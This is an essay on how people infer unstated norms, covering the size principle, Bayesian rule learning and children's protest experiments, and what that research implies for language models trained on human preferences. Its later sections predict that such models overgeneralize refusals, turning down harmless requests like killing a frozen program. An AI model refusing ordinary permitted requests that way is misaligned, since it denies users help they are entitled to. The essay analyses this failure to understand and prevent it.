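# What research on how people learn unstated norms implies for AI models trained on human feedback

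## Unstated norms and training on human preferences

People learn many rules of conduct that nobody states to them. A newcomer to a country learns how close to stand in conversation by noticing where others stand and that people step back slightly when they feel crowded. Most locals could not give the right distance in centimetres.

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn some of their behavior from people's reactions. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give answers of the preferred kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another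 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred the longer answer. The training data include the question, the two answers and the choice, but no reason for the choice.

People learning unstated norms and language models trained on human feedback both have to work out rules from approval and disapproval. Psychologists have studied for decades how people do this, and their models and experiments give grounds for predicting where a language model trained this way should succeed and go wrong.

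### Norms, sanctions and scope

A norm is a group's shared standard for whether behaviour is acceptable, upheld by the group's reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. A sanction is any reaction that marks an act as unacceptable, from a frown to exclusion. Sanctions are the disapproving part of evaluative feedback, which also includes praise, rewards and ratings.

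The scope of a norm is the set of acts, people and situations it applies to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of hitting someone, which is allowed in a boxing match but forbidden in daily life. A learner can understand the content of a norm but badly misjudge its scope.

What people commonly do is different from what they think one ought to do. Most people in an office may eat at noon, and most may also avoid reading a neighbour's screen. Someone who only counted behaviour would find these two regularities equally firm. Colleagues' reactions distinguish them, because nobody is offended when someone eats at two, but a person who reads a neighbour's screen gets a disapproving look.

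Language models have the same gap. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so it learns what people commonly write, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Training on human approval is meant to teach the model what it ought to say.

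An unstated, or implicit, norm is one that nobody tells the learner in words, so the learner must infer it from behaviour and reactions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit" more strictly. It defines explicit norms as those people can formulate precisely, such as laws, and implicit norms as those they cannot, such as conversational distance. People who share a culture agree about the cases of an implicit norm but cannot produce a rule that covers them. When a guest has to infer from a row of shoes by the door that shoes come off in a particular house, the norm is implicit only in the first sense, because the hosts could easily state it. Much of what raters teach a model is probably of this kind.

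The theory treats a person as an actor with something like a language model in the head. In each situation, the actor in effect asks what a person like them does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern. Explicit norms are stored in memory as sentences and affect an act only when the actor recalls them. Repetition stores implicit norms in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. This would explain why people lower their voices indoors without thinking about it, and why distraction hardly disturbs the habit. It also implies that further repetition can change an implicit norm, while argument barely does. Leibo and colleagues expect the implicit norm to win when the two kinds conflict, and they compare this with the experience that changing a model's weights alters its behaviour more robustly than an instruction in the prompt does.

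In this account, sanctions work by conveying information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the remark punishes nobody, because the prime minister never hears it, but it changes the friend's idea of what prime ministers may do. Preference training has no way to use a reaction as information in this sense, because it converts each one into a score to maximize. Experiments with adults can test whether people also treat rewards and punishments as scores or read them as messages.

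Leibo and colleagues' main argument for their theory is its parsimony. They grant that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts, but say the modeller must first put in the payoffs by hand. But the theory starts by assuming that people work like language models, so a comparison between the two cannot count that likeness as a finding.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to behaviour

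*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the procedure that most later work builds on. OpenAI used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model by training it further on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairs of answers per prompt. Any two contractors agreed on which answer in a pair was better 72.6% of the time.

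The contractors had detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, so many of the norms they applied were explicit to them. In this step, the model received only the outcomes of their comparisons, and none of the instructions or chat messages.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

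P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers usually build the reward model, which estimates these scores, by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

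The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change it. Comparisons therefore convey less than a norm does, because they rank answers without classing any of them as acceptable or unacceptable. If both answers are socially unacceptable, evaluators still prefer the milder one, and training still raises its score relative to the other. Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero, but this was a convention to keep training stable, not a threshold of acceptability.

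In the final step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this tends to go wrong, since the reward model is imperfect and the training can find answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

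average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p(y) is the probability that the model under training gives answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The best possible solution has a simple form:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

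An answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ q). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so q maximizes the objective.

The constant β sets how strongly a difference in reward changes the model's behavior, with lower values allowing larger changes. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer nine times in ten and a hedged one once in ten, and the hedged answer scores one point higher. At the optimum, the hedged answer's share rises to 11% with β at 10, 23% at 1, 45% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used in their experiments. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead means that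 raters choose the hedged answer 73% of the time, so at a low β the optimal model almost always gives an answer that raters only moderately prefer. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which solves the same formula for the reward. An answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

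The optimum resembles Bayes' rule, with the starting probability as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the formula adjusts the probabilities of individual answers, whereas a person inferring a norm weighs possible rules. It also assumes that scores exist for every prompt, including the vast majority that no rater has judged. The scores on those prompts depend on how the network generalizes, which therefore determines the scope of a learned norm.

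### What a single choice leaves open

The rater who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may have wanted the correct name, since Zuma left office in 2018. But the same choice also fits other rules, which would lead to different responses to a question like "What is seven times eight?"

| Rule that fits the choice | What it favours for "What is seven times eight?" |
|---|---|
| Give the correct answer | "56" or any other answer that contains 56 |
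| Give the longer answer | 56, with a paragraph on multiplication |
| Answer in polite full sentences | "Seven times eight is 56." |
| Warn that the answer may be wrong | 56, with advice to check it |
| Warn that the answer may be wrong if the facts can change | 56, with no warning |

The two rules about warnings differ only in scope, and nothing in the original choice favours either of them.

People rule out implausible reasons for a choice without noticing that they do so. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, observers assume that small classes or the liberal arts had something to do with it, not that the student prefers names early in the alphabet. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), who give this example in *From Weights to Words*, argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason. Language models can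 list sensible reasons when asked why somebody might have made a choice, but this knowledge does not constrain what their weights learn from the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore had a language model name the likely reasons in advance and confined the preference model to those. In two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449, this model predicted people's further choices better than a preference model confined to random dimensions.

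More choices help a learner eliminate rules that don't fit and, if it follows the size principle, favour the narrower of those that remain. But they help only if the pairs of answers differ in the right respects. If the politer answer is always the longer one too, even a million comparisons won't show whether raters cared about politeness or length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a learner can't learn anything about a trait from a dataset in which both answers always share it.

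Movva and colleagues looked for traits that predict raters' choices in seven widely used datasets, holding the length of the answers constant. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, answers formatted with headings, lists and bold type were 19 percentage points more likely to win, and refusals were 31 points less likely. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Reddit users favoured jokes and slang, which raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM marked down. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and LMArena voters may not care about bold type itself. A model can still learn to produce it, because training can pick up traits that did not cause the raters' choices.

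### Three questions and two kinds of learner

The answer about the South African president can illustrate three questions about any model trained on preferences:

- Does it apply what it has learned too widely, and start attaching warnings to arithmetic? This is overgeneralization, the use of a norm outside its scope.
- Does it fit the norm to the context, so that it warns a journalist checking a fact but leaves the warning out when the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message, asks for one-word quiz answers?
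- Does it recover from contradictory feedback, when some raters reward the warning and others mark it down, or when a later round of training reverses an earlier one?

Research on people, much of it on children, addresses all three. The results do not automatically apply to models, because children and models differ as learners in at least four ways.

**Prior knowledge.** A model has already learned a great deal about norms before preference training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to predict how appropriate Americans would find each of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Its predictions were closer to the average ratings than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. The comparison somewhat favored the model, which had to predict the average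 while participants gave their own opinions. GPT-4.5 was also a finished chat model, so its accuracy can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Some of its errors were large. On a scale from 0 to 9, it predicted 2.7 for reading in church, while people's average rating was 6.4. Models also seem to predict sanctions less well than norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models' predictions of how people respond to norm violations with people's own accounts and found that the predictions were consistently more punitive.

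**Number of examples.** A child who talks too loudly in a library gets a few disapproving looks. By contrast, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings that yield an estimated 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs of responses, based on the number of prompts and the number of pairs per ranking. That is enough to teach a model a subtle norm, but also enough to reinforce an accidental one.

A child can tell a parent's objection from a little brother's and weigh them differently. The reward model for InstructGPT received only a prompt and an answer, with no information about the rater. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula assumes all raters share one set of preferences. This assumption does little harm when raters are similar. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their contractors, the models were 72.4% accurate on those contractors and 69.6% accurate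 on the rest. The assumption is much harder to defend across groups as different as Reddit users and hired raters.

**Learning during use.** A child keeps learning from each reaction, but a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. A user's objection affects the model only as text in the conversation, through in-context learning. Leibo and colleagues compare in-context learning to the brain's fast memory for single episodes, and fine-tuning to the slow process that turns such memories into habit. The correction doesn't carry over to the next user unless the developers later train the model on the conversation, or the product saves a note and puts it back into the prompt.

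## Theory: inferring a rule's scope from examples

A newcomer to a library hears the librarian reproach a reader for taking a phone call. Phone calls are evidently unacceptable there, but the rule behind the reproach might cover all talking, or any noise at all. Bayesian models of learning treat the newcomer's problem as one of weighing candidate rules. Each rule has a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before the reproach, and a likelihood, which is how probable the observed examples would be if that rule were the real one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

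P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each rule's product by the sum of the products for all candidate rules gives that rule's probability. To judge whether a new act is forbidden, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that forbid it.

### The size principle

Suppose the newcomer considers only two rules. The narrow one forbids four kinds of act that use the voice: phone calls, conversation, reading aloud and singing. The broad one forbids ten kinds of noise, namely those four and six others, such as eating crisps and dragging a chair. The newcomer then hears three reproaches, all for using the voice, so both rules fit. But if each reproach concerns a random one of the forbidden kinds, any particular kind has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and only 1/10 under the broad one. Three reproaches therefore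 favour the narrow rule by

(1/4)³ / (1/10)³ = (10/4)³ ≈ 15.6 to 1

Under the size principle, among rules that fit all the examples, the narrower one gains support with every new example, and its advantage grows exponentially. If a library forbade all noise, it would be an odd coincidence that the librarian only ever objected to voices. May (2023) explains the idea with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks one of several dice with six to ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 459 to 1.

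The prior can delay this effect. Suppose the newcomer is from a country where libraries forbid all noise, and starts out thinking the broad rule is five times as probable as the narrow one. After three reproaches, the narrow rule is only 15.6/5, or about 3.1, times as probable as the broad one.

| Reproaches, all for using the voice | Evidence for the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule, even prior | Probability of the narrow rule, 5 to 1 prior for the broad rule |
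|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | 33% |
| 2 | 6.25 to 1 | 86% | 56% |
| 3 | 15.6 to 1 | 94% | 76% |
| 5 | 97.7 to 1 | 99% | 95% |

The probability that eating crisps is forbidden is the same as the probability of the broad rule. After three reproaches, that probability is 6% for a newcomer with an even prior and 24% for the one who expected silence. A single reproach for eating crisps would make both certain of the broad rule, because that reproach has zero probability under the narrow rule.

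A learner who gave every conceivable rule the same prior would never generalize. The size principle would always favour the narrowest rule that fits the evidence, which forbids only the acts that have already drawn a reproach. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) conclude in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that a learner needs a prior in favour of broader rules to infer a broad rule from examples that also fit a narrower one.

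### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

The rule "don't steal" forbids taking other people's things, but few people think it also forbids letting someone else steal. A utilitarian, who cares only about outcomes, would want as few thefts as possible, whoever commits them. Some psychologists explain such distinctions between doing and allowing by emotional reactions, others by an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle can explain them instead.

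A child who hears that breaking a promise is wrong could infer an act-based rule, which forbids the child to break promises, or a consequence-based rule, which also forbids allowing others to break theirs. Every violation of the first rule also violates the second, so they are nested like the library rules. Adults mostly correct children for what they have done themselves. These corrections fit both rules, but by the size principle they make the narrower, act-based rule more probable, so the child doesn't need to be told that allowing is permitted. May notes that the same argument applies to intended and merely foreseen harm, since a rule against only intended harm is again the narrower one.

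But people draw the act-based conclusion faster than the size principle alone justifies. In the 2016 experiments, participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of somebody intentionally causing an outcome. If the consequence-based rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any example.

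Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, asked where such an expectation could come from. It might be innate. Or people might have noticed that most of the rules they know are act-based, and so expect the next one to be act-based too. An expectation about new rules that someone forms from rules already learned is called an overhypothesis. Ayars and Nichols tested in three studies whether people form them:

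- Participants learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules, followed by a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based ones were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome.
- Participants learned either one or three consequence-based rules. Three produced a stronger expectation that the next rule would be of the same kind.
- Participants read laws that punished either deliberate acts or accidents. Those who had read about the accident laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

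Three consequence-based rules should have more effect than one. Consider­ing every possible share of consequence-based rules equally likely at first, a learner who has seen n rules, k of them consequence-based, gives the next rule a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being consequence-based. If all the rules seen are consequence-based, that probability is 2/3 after one rule and 4/5 after three. The participants already knew many rules, so their expectations should have moved less, but in the same direction.

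The experiments show that learning a handful of rules can shift the expectation. They don't show that people originally acquired it this way, because an innate expectation might be just as easy to shift. For scope, where the expectation came from matters less than the fact that it can change, because someone who has learned several broad rules in a row will read the next ambiguous one more broadly.

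### Learning from people who comply

Newcomers see many more people following norms than breaking them, but compliance is harder to interpret than a reproach. A diner who carries a tray back to the counter may be following a norm or may just like tidiness. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people distinguish these explanations by assuming that everyone in a situation is subject to the same norms but has different desires. Each returned tray is therefore evidence about the same norm, even though observers can infer little about one diner's tidiness from another's.

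Tan and Ong tested this with 200 Americans and two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has seen it, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops a piece of paper in the street, and Darcy can object. For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the characters' desires were, and how people would act with or without them. Tan and Ong put these estimates into several Bayesian models and compared the results with what other participants inferred about the norm and the desires from the characters' actions.

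Participants thought the norm less likely after seeing somebody break it, and more likely again after seeing an onlooker object. The models reproduced this pattern. The best model on average assumed that norms affect both what people want and, separately, what they do. Its predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.939, compared with 0.931 and 0.905 for two rival models. In the tray story, a model without any norms did exactly as well as the best overall model. The experiment therefore supports the general idea better than any particular version of it. Many participants were also sure of the norms before anything happened, which left them little to infer.

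In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built artificial agents on the same assumption. A Markov game is a model in which several agents, each with its own rewards, act step by step and change a shared environment. In their game, agents gathered apples near a river that slowly became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and had to work out which of 68 candidate norms were in force.

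The newcomer assumes that the others know the norms and comply with them while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate norm, it calculates how valuable every possible action would be to an agent bound by that norm. This value is called Q. It then assumes that agents choose by a noisy-rational rule, which makes good actions likely and bad ones rare without ruling them out:

P(action | norm) ∝ exp(Q(action))

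If the newcomer sees an agent pass up an apple in foreign territory, its belief in a ban on taking such apples rises, because an agent bound by the ban is more likely to pass up the apple than one free to take it. The newcomer updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one. This shortcut is necessary because 68 norms can form 2⁶⁸ different sets, about 300 billion billion, which is too many to consider one by one.

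By the end, the newcomer had adopted 83% of the five real norms on average. Earlier systems that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps, although they did not start with a list of candidate norms that included the real ones. The newcomer mainly missed a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer took their failure as a sign that there was no such duty.

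The newcomer also adopted many norms that did not exist. Only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. Some of the false ones came from accidents of the environment. For example, cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Others were near-duplicates of real norms with a different pollution threshold. Because the newcomer assessed each norm on its own, finding the right threshold did not make it less confident in the wrong ones.

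The size principle gives another reason to expect this from a learner that sees only compliance. Suppose there are 20 kinds of act in the library, of which the narrow rule permits 16 and the broad rule permits 10. If the newcomer watches three people do things that both rules permit, and people choose at random among permitted acts, the evidence favours the broad rule by (16/10)³, or about 4.1 to 1. Examples of compliance therefore favour broad prohibitions, the opposite of the effect of seeing violations.

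Learners who assume that norms are shared can create new ones. When Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together with no experienced agents to learn from, each treated the others' behaviour as evidence of existing norms. They converged on a common set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

### Where the examples come from

The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the cases that the rule covers, which psychologists call strong sampling. This assumption fails if the newcomer chooses what to test, which is called weak sampling. Suppose the newcomer takes a phone call, then sings, then reads aloud, and gets a reproach each time. Both rules predict all three reproaches with certainty, and the acts all involved the voice only because the newcomer picked them. The reproaches therefore favour neither rule, and a newcomer who started at 5 to 1 for the broad rule would still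 be at 5 to 1 after three hundred like them. To tell the rules apart, the newcomer has to test an act that only the broad rule forbids, such as eating crisps.

A learner can also assume strong sampling when it doesn't hold. If the librarian dislikes all noise but corrects only loud voices, the newcomer will grow more confident in a rule that is too narrow.

Teaching can make the inference safer. *Rational rules*, Nichols's book on moral learning, also explains how people come to believe that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. May calls the proposed mechanism pedagogical sampling. A teacher who sets out to tell a child what is forbidden would have mentioned crisps if they were forbidden, so the omission is evidence that they are allowed.

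Children learn the limits of grammatical rules even though they hear mostly correct sentences and get little correction. For example, they eventually stop saying things like "Mom laughed the baby". Mark Gold, who studied this kind of learning mathematically, pointed out that a learner who guesses too large a language from correct sentences alone will never encounter a sentence that exposes the mistake. But *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) shows that under fairly mild assumptions about how the sentences are sampled, an algorithm can recover from overgeneralization with probability 1, given enough data and computing time.

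People switch between the two assumptions depending on where they think the examples come from. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order and never in the second, and participants learned that it was incorrect in the third. Everyone got the same sentences and learned which were correct. One group was told that an adult speaker of the language had produced the correct sentences and a child the incorrect ones. The other group judged whether each sentence was correct and then got feedback.

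The first group, who thought they were seeing a speaker's natural output, treated the missing sentence as evidence. They overwhelmingly judged the verb to be wrong in the second word order, since a speaker would presumably have used it there if it were allowed. The second group, who were learning to attach labels to sentences, did not treat the missing sentence as evidence, and most of them judged the verb to be correct in that order, in line with the other verbs.

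### A prediction for models trained on preferences

In *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths compare these two ways of learning to two kinds of machine learning. A generative model learns how probable each example is, while a discriminative model learns only which label or response goes with a given input. Neither they nor the others who developed these theories of norm learning applied these ideas to preference training, so the prediction that follows is an inference from their work and the training formulas.

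When developers fine-tune a model on good answers, they adjust it to make each recorded answer y probable given its prompt x. The training score is the sum of log P(y | x) over the examples. The size principle depends on the probability of the whole example, including the prompt:

P(x, y | rule) = P(x | rule) × P(y | x, rule)

In the library example, 1/4 and 1/10 are values of the first factor, the probability that a violation would be of this kind. Fine-tuning leaves this factor out because it takes the prompts as given. Two rules that produce the same answers to all the training prompts therefore get the same score, however much they differ on other prompts.

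The same is true of training on comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula also takes the prompt as given. Suppose raters compare answers to 1,000 requests for help with violence, all of which contain the word "kill", and always prefer a refusal. The rules "refuse to help with violence" and "refuse any request that contains the word 'kill'" fit these choices equally well, so the data provide no evidence against refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

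A single comparison on that question would separate the two rules. Suppose the probability that raters prefer the helpful answer is 95% under the narrow rule and 5% under the broad one. If they do prefer it, the training loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) is about 0.05 for the narrow rule and 3.0 for the broad one.

A model trained only on examples where a norm applies should overgeneralize the norm if its prior tendencies favour a wide scope. Counterexamples would correct this, but more examples of the same kind would not. A person who assumes strong sampling should instead narrow the rule as these one-sided examples accumulate, so the person's rule and the model's should differ more as the data grow. The kind of error to expect from the model is over-refusal, where it turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

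The losing answer in a preference pair shows only what not to say in response to that prompt. It doesn't show which prompts the preference no longer applies to. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model helps only partly. It discourages refusals on harmless prompts if the final training step includes such prompts and the reward model doesn't favour refusing them. If the reward model has itself learned the broad rule, this step will spread the mistake.

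When the examples don't settle how widely a rule applies, a model's existing knowledge may lead it to infer a narrow rule. A model that predicts Americans' views of everyday norms as well as GPT-4.5 does may well have learned that killing a program is harmless. But *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) found that language models learn a concept from examples in the prompt more easily when its logical description is short. If fine-tuning has a similar bias, it should often favour wide rules, because each exception lengthens a rule's description.

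Pretraining is different, because it covers questions as well as answers. In principle, a model could learn from what is missing from the data. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) tested this by training small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The trained models assigned lower probability to sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" than to ones like "Tommy made Mary laugh". According to one theory of how children learn this, repeatedly hearing the second form teaches them that the first is wrong.

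For a given verb, such as "laugh", the researchers removed sentences like "made Mary laugh" from the training text and compared the result with removing equally many other uses of the verb. The theory predicts that this should make the wrong form, "laughed Mary", more probable, but it became less probable. The models had apparently learned from "made Mary laugh" that "laughed Mary" was possible too, perhaps because verbs like "boil" allow both constructions. Removing such sentences for all verbs at once had the predicted effect, but it was weak. Even a model trained to predict everything does not automatically use missing examples the way a Bayesian learner would.

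Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested the size principle on examples in the prompt. They told five models, including GPT-4o, that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether it would also produce others. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, people conclude that the program produces numbers ending in 3. Of the numbers up to 100, ten end in 3 and fifty are odd, so the four examples favour "ends in 3" over "odd" by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. Asked directly, the models showed no strong preference for narrower rules. When the prompt listed each number's properties, the models shifted towards narrower rules, and GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. These models are now old, but the result still suggests that a model can have learned the relevant properties and yet not use them to narrow a rule unless the prompt brings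 them up.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

The prediction about one-sided data follows from the training formulas and would hold even if people were not Bayesian. But the expected difference between models and people depends on the Bayesian account, which has drawn several objections.

Nobody can weigh every conceivable rule, but defenders of the Bayesian account reply that people only need to consider a few good candidates. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) has a language model propose rules in ordinary English and then weighs them by Bayesian inference. The combination closely matches human judgments, including how they change as the number of examples grows from a few to dozens. This approach makes the calculation feasible, but the result depends heavily on which rules are proposed, since a learner can't adopt a rule that never comes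 to mind. Shortcuts can also introduce errors, as happened with the near-duplicate norms in Oldenburg and Tan's game.

**The prior allows too much freedom.** With a suitable prior, a Bayesian model can fit almost any judgment. Partington and colleagues found that adults and children extended a new rule beyond the group in which they had seen violations more often than a model with an even prior would. They suggest that people have learned to expect norms to apply broadly (an overhypothesis), or that people give a broad rule extra credit for fitting the evidence.

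However, a fixed preference for broad rules does not explain the adults' responses. When all four violations came from a group that made up 20% of the population, adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time. If these rates reflect the model's probabilities, the prior odds for the broad rule must be about 240 to 1. When the violations came from a group of 80%, the rate was 48%, which requires prior odds of only about 2 to 1. Some participants may have assumed weak sampling and ignored the size of the group. Group size affects people's judgments in the direction the size principle predicts, but much less strongly than the formula predicts.

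People might compare a new case with the examples they remember instead of inferring a rule. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that the leading models of categorization and of generalization make qualitatively different predictions. The standard models based on remembered examples don't require a category to shrink as more examples arrive. But similarity to the examples cannot fully explain Hsu and Griffiths's result, because their two groups saw the same sentences and judged the missing one differently.

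**Broad rules are common.** May points out that people often wrong each other by omission, as with unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A theory that explains why people read rules narrowly must also explain how they learn broad rules that also forbid omissions. Nichols can reply that learners adopt a broad rule once they see examples that only it covers, such as a reproach for a forgotten birthday. This is a fair answer if such reproaches are frequent enough, but the theory doesn't establish that they are.

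Nichols emphasizes that parents mostly tell children the rules. May replies that parents rarely spell out the exceptions, and that children probably learn from experience and some deliberation that white lies are often acceptable. Adults also revise norms when they notice inconsistencies. Many Americans, for example, came to accept gay people after someone they already loved and respected came out, and May argues that this looks nothing like correcting a sampling error. The size principle can explain how a learner infers a rule's scope from other people's judgments, but not why those people change their minds.

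## Experiments with children: norms inferred from watching others

Adults already know most of the norms around them, as many of Tan and Ong's participants did, so it is hard to observe them inferring a new one. Developmental psychologists avoid this problem by inventing games and showing them to young children, who spend much of their day learning how things are done.

### The protest method

A three-year-old who puts her shoes by the door may be following a norm, copying her brother or trying to avoid a scolding, and her behaviour alone doesn't show which. Toddlers also can't explain in an interview what is allowed and why, as older children can. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, therefore studied what young children do when somebody else gets a rule wrong. A child gains nothing by correcting another player's mistake, so one who does probably thinks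 the rule applies to other people as well as herself.

One game used a polystyrene board with a gutter at one end, a toy block, and two pieces of wood that fit together into a bat. An adult put the bat together, pushed the block across the board into the gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated that as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet named Max came in, announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board.

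In a control version, the adult presented pushing and tilting as two things one can do with the board and gave neither a name. Max then said only that he was going to show the child something, and tilted the board as before. If children objected only because they disliked tilting, they would object equally often in both versions.

The researchers sorted the children's objections into normative protest, which used the language of right and wrong ("It does not go like this!"), and imperative protest, which consisted of orders ("Take the stick!"). An order might only mean that the child wanted to see the stick used.

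The researchers tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, each on two games in which Max made a mistake and two in which he didn't. The three-year-olds protested in normative terms much more often in the games with a mistake. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, estimate from the published averages that they did so in about half of those games. The two-year-olds used normative words about equally often with or without a mistake. But when the researchers also counted orders, the two-year-olds objected more to the mistake. They may understand that Max is doing it wrong before they have the words to say so, though orders alone are weaker evidence.

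### Norms that nobody taught

The adult in the daxing game gave the children a lot of help by naming the right action and marking the other as a mistake. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed 64 three-year-olds similar games, but the adult never named the action or said anything about a right way to do it.

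For half of the children, the adult took the objects out of his own box and acted as if he had done this many times. For the other half, he came across a box he didn't know, said "Huh, what's that?", and performed the same action as if he were making it up on the spot. The researchers also varied whether the adult appeared to be teaching. He either called the child by name and made eye contact, or was a stranger who sat at another table, talked to himself and never looked at the child.

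Children objected to Max's different action in an average of 2.47 of four games when the adult had seemed to know the objects, compared with 1.13 when the adult had seemed to improvise. Teaching the children directly made no difference. When the adult seemed to know the objects, 15 of the 16 children who were shown the action directly protested at least once, as did 14 of the 16 who had only watched a stranger. When the adult seemed to improvise, the numbers were nine and eight of 16.

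Copying can't explain the whole difference in how often the children protested. They copied the confident adult more often, so they might have objected more simply because Max did something other than what they had just done themselves. But among games in which children had copied the action in full, they still protested in 70% after the confident demonstration and 42% after the improvised one.

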